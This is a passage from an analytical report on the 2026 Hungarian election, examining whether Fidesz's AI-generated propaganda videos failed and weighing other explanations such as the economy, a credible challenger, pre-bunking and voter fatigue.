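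Magyar knew Fidesz from the inside and also used leaks to predict its attacks. *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story* (Demeny and Krekó, 2026) argues that voters therefore saw the smears as expected claims rather than revelations. Political Capital gives the example of an alleged sex video of two prominent Tisza politicians, and suggests that the advance warning may have discouraged pro-government media from fully using the story.

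Journalists and experts did something similar about Russia. Urbán singled out the analyst András Rácz, who described possible interference in advance and, in her view, with astonishing accuracy. Fidesz had spent months showing Magyar taking orders from Kyiv and Brussels, but by late March more of Medián's respondents thought election interference was likely from Russia, the foreign power associated with Orbán (48 percent), than from Ukraine (26 percent) or the EU (24 percent).

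Leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian officials also contributed to this. Investigative outlets reported that Péter Szijjártó, the foreign minister, had discussed EU sanctions with his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov. Tisza used the reports to argue that Orbán himself had endangered Hungary's sovereignty. Voters who accepted that argument would have found it odd to see Magyar portrayed as the foreign agent.

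The case for pre-bunking is reasonable, but no known study has tested it in Hungary by comparing voters who heard Magyar's warnings with similar voters who didn't. The examples mostly concern smears and Russian operations, and it is unclear how many of the AI videos he predicted. He responded to the lectern and telephone videos after they came out.

Politicians can also use pre-bunking against true accusations. Tisza's app did leak its users' data, for example, but supporters who had learned to expect lies about Magyar could easily have dismissed reports of the leak as another lie.

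Magyar also made fun of the videos. He suggested that Orbán record the "original version" of the telephone video with Putin, and other people made altered posters. *Breaking the Spell*, which the pro-democracy group D-Hub published after the election, describes Magyar turning AI propaganda into his own content and calls Orbán's AI offensive a flop. Jokes let supporters share a reply without explaining why the original is false, but they can also show the original to people who had missed it. There are no figures on which effect was larger.

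### AI in the opposition's campaign

Magyar used far fewer AI videos than Fidesz. *Breaking the Spell* says his campaign used little AI content, relying instead on rallies, livestreams, memes and posts by supporters. EDMO also found no comparable volume of AI content from opposition parties. Tisza did mislead voters in more traditional ways. For example, its programme wrongly claimed that some prices had risen 15- to 24-fold between 2010 and 2025.

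The exception was the Democratic Coalition, an older opposition party. Demény and colleagues found six lifelike AI videos that Ellenszél, a news site with ties to the party, posted on Facebook between 4 and 7 February. In each, an interviewer asks ethnic Hungarians living abroad whether they will vote in the Hungarian election. They answer that they will vote for Orbán or Fidesz, then laugh mockingly. By 10 March, each video had between 141,000 and 330,000 views.

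The videos supported the party's promise to take the vote away from Hungarians living abroad. The videos were broadly accurate about how such people vote, since 84 percent of postal votes went to Fidesz. But the people in them were invented, and their laughter made real voters in neighbouring countries look as if they enjoyed harming Hungary.

These videos were arguably more deceptive than NEM's straitjacket film, because street interviews are common on Facebook. But they reached far fewer people, and the Democratic Coalition won no seats. Ellenszél's link to the party does not prove that the party commissioned the videos.

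### Other explanations for the defeat

#### Living standards and a credible opponent

Many observers think the election was mainly about domestic issues. Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day*, a monitoring mission report, lists corruption, declining public services, inflation and the enrichment of the elite as decisive issues. In a survey cited by the Polish research institute OSW (2026), 69 percent of respondents said living conditions had worsened.

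That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OSW found that almost all opposition voters complained, while government supporters were much more positive. Some people may have turned against Fidesz because their lives had become harder, but others may have judged the economy more harshly because they already disliked Fidesz.

Urbán and Krekó disagreed about how much the economy mattered. Urbán had begun to change her mind before the vote, after hearing an argument on a podcast that economic data could predict election results and that propaganda made little difference. She thought the forecasts had been good and that researchers, herself included, may have slightly overestimated the influence of the propaganda media. Krekó was wary of economic explanations because he knew of many cases where political messages had outweighed the economy.

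Hungary's history partly supports Krekó. Demeny and Krekó note that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that Fidesz had managed to blame others for them in three earlier elections. They think the main change was the arrival of a believable alternative. In a June 2025 Medián survey, 53 percent of respondents considered Magyar a competent potential prime minister, and 44 percent said the same of Orbán. Slightly more respondents expected Tisza to win than expected Fidesz to.

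Krekó also pointed to the 2024 pardon scandal. Fidesz had built its campaigns on protecting children and families, and in his view its communication lost its "magic" after the scandal.

Magyar then kept the campaign on domestic subjects. *Breaking the Spell* describes him touring hospitals with a thermometer during heat waves to show how hot the wards were. He visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 local groups known as Tisza Islands organised supporters. Máté Varga, an activist who contributed to the report, summed up the victory as "ground organizing". If he is right, this work did more to counter the AI campaign than any direct response to the imagery.

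#### Fatigue and distrust of AI

Krekó and colleagues call the public's rejection of political AI a key reason the imagery only partly succeeded. The 90 percent figure doesn't prove this, because people can disapprove of a campaign method and still remember its message. The question also covered "manipulated" videos, which few people would defend, and one about clearly labelled satire might have produced a different answer.

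Urbán thought Fidesz had used AI badly, "too early and in too cheap a way". She cited pictures of Manfred Weber leading Magyar on a leash, which even unsophisticated voters could recognise as suspicious. She said most comments on such pictures objected to them, even on the pages of pro-government media. Commenters are not a representative sample, and Tisza's supporters were particularly active online, but objections on friendly pages were still a bad sign for Fidesz.

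Krekó put more weight on general fatigue. He thought voters had grown tired of professional, well-funded state disinformation, so that spending more on it no longer produced better results. Political Capital made the same argument about AI in particular in its July study and said that Fidesz's messages had reached saturation.

Urbán's and Krekó's explanations have different implications. If the videos failed because they looked poorly made, a later campaign with better models could do much better. If people were tired of the accusations, more realistic imagery would not help. The execution film is a partial test because it looked realistic and still caused outrage. However, outrage among Fidesz's opponents does not show how undecided voters felt.

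Urbán also suggested that propaganda had mobilised the people who didn't believe it, especially the young. She said researchers had focused on those who fell for the propaganda and paid too little attention to everyone else. Turnout rose by more than nine points to 79 percent, the highest since the return to democracy. That is consistent with her theory, but a race that looked close, a popular challenger and a large ground campaign could also explain the rise.

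Urbán and Krekó also considered the loss of online political advertising important. Urbán said Fidesz still had the money but could no longer spend it as effectively.

#### A party that believed its own story

Political Capital argues that Fidesz's leaders came to believe their own propaganda. They had told the public for years that Orbán was irreplaceable and the opposition hopeless, and government-aligned pollsters kept reporting comfortable Fidesz leads. Political Capital calls these polls "opium" for the governing camp and quotes a Fidesz politician who admitted after the election, "We deceived ourselves".

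This helps explain why Fidesz kept making war films while fear of war was falling, because a party that expected to win had little reason to ask whether its campaign was working. It doesn't explain why voters were unmoved, so the other explanations are still needed.

These explanations also have fewer independent sources than the number of publications suggests. Krekó, who directs Political Capital, and Demény wrote or co-wrote several of the main analyses, all of which draw on the same March survey. The analyses' agreement therefore adds little to the evidence.

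### Balázs Orbán's account

Balázs Orbán, who ran the Fidesz campaign and posted the lectern video, discussed the defeat on the YouTube channel Különutas in July 2026. According to HVG's *Bárki jelentkezett volna rá, szívesen átadtam volna, nem jelentkezett senki* (2026), he said that the party had misjudged the strategic situation and that, in hindsight, it should have adopted a completely different strategy, perhaps one or two years before the election rather than nine or ten months before.

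He said Viktor Orbán had wanted somebody to manage the campaign and that he would gladly have handed over the job, but nobody else volunteered. At ten past seven on election night, he told his colleagues that the outcome was clear and they should go home.

His account supports the view that Fidesz misread the country. It is also convenient for him, because he dates the misjudgment much earlier, which shifts some of the blame away from the campaign he ran. Nine or ten months before the vote, in the summer of 2025, NEM was spending heavily on attacks on Magyar.

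HVG's report doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear what effect he thought the videos had. He showed no sign of regretting their message. He called Magyar "a scion of Fidel Castro" who was unworthy of his office, and said that "liberal tyranny" had not been just campaign talk. He had carried on where Fidesz left off on 12 April, Haász (2026) commented in the headline of *Teljesen más stratégiával kellett volna ennek nekimenni*.

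### Whether the imagery failed

No study has isolated the effect of Fidesz's AI videos. The party might have done even worse without them, so its defeat doesn't show that they failed.

Polls offer limited evidence of the imagery's effect on voters. Magyar was already ahead of Orbán on competence in June 2025, before most of the best-known videos appeared. In Medián's poll of 17 to 20 March, Tisza led by 23 points among firm voters, up from 20 in an earlier survey, according to Daily News Hungary. The AI campaign didn't noticeably reduce Tisza's lead in those polls, though other events in the same months could have hidden a small effect.

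The videos may have helped Fidesz keep its voters. Political Capital believes that they mainly reinforced existing loyalties, and 78 percent of Fidesz voters accepted the claim that Ukraine was trying to draw Hungary into the war. But those voters also watched pro-government television and saw the billboards, and many would probably have stayed with Orbán anyway. The same study suggests that the AI videos may have made some Fidesz voters more sceptical. The videos could have reinforced loyalty in some people and raised doubts in others, but no one has measured either effect.

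Researchers face the same difficulty when the target of a fake loses. Demény and colleagues describe a fake recording that spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. The last polls had put the rival party Smer ahead by 0.5 to 1.5 points, and it won by about 5 points. In the study's Hungarian version, they write that the recording presumably played a part. It may have, but polls can miss by that much without a deepfake, so Smer's victory is weak evidence that the recording worked. The same caution applies to treating Fidesz's defeat as evidence that its videos failed.

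Whether the videos worked depends partly on what counts as success. Tisza's lead of more than 900,000 list votes was far too large for a slight effect to change the winner. Denying Tisza a two-thirds majority would have taken a much smaller effect than winning the election. Tisza needed 133 seats and won 141, so if the videos had saved Fidesz about nine more constituencies, Magyar would probably have been unable to change the constitution without votes from other parties.

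An experiment could have measured some of this by showing the videos to randomly chosen voters and comparing their opinions with those of voters who hadn't seen them. The results from Bence Tuzson's constituency, where the anonymous pages concentrated their AI war films, might still help. Tuzson lost, but so did all except ten of Fidesz's constituency candidates. If his vote fell less than that of Fidesz candidates in similar places near Budapest, the advertisements may have helped him. If it fell just as much, they probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect because he was also a well-known minister and other pages were attacking his opponent, but the election results needed are public.
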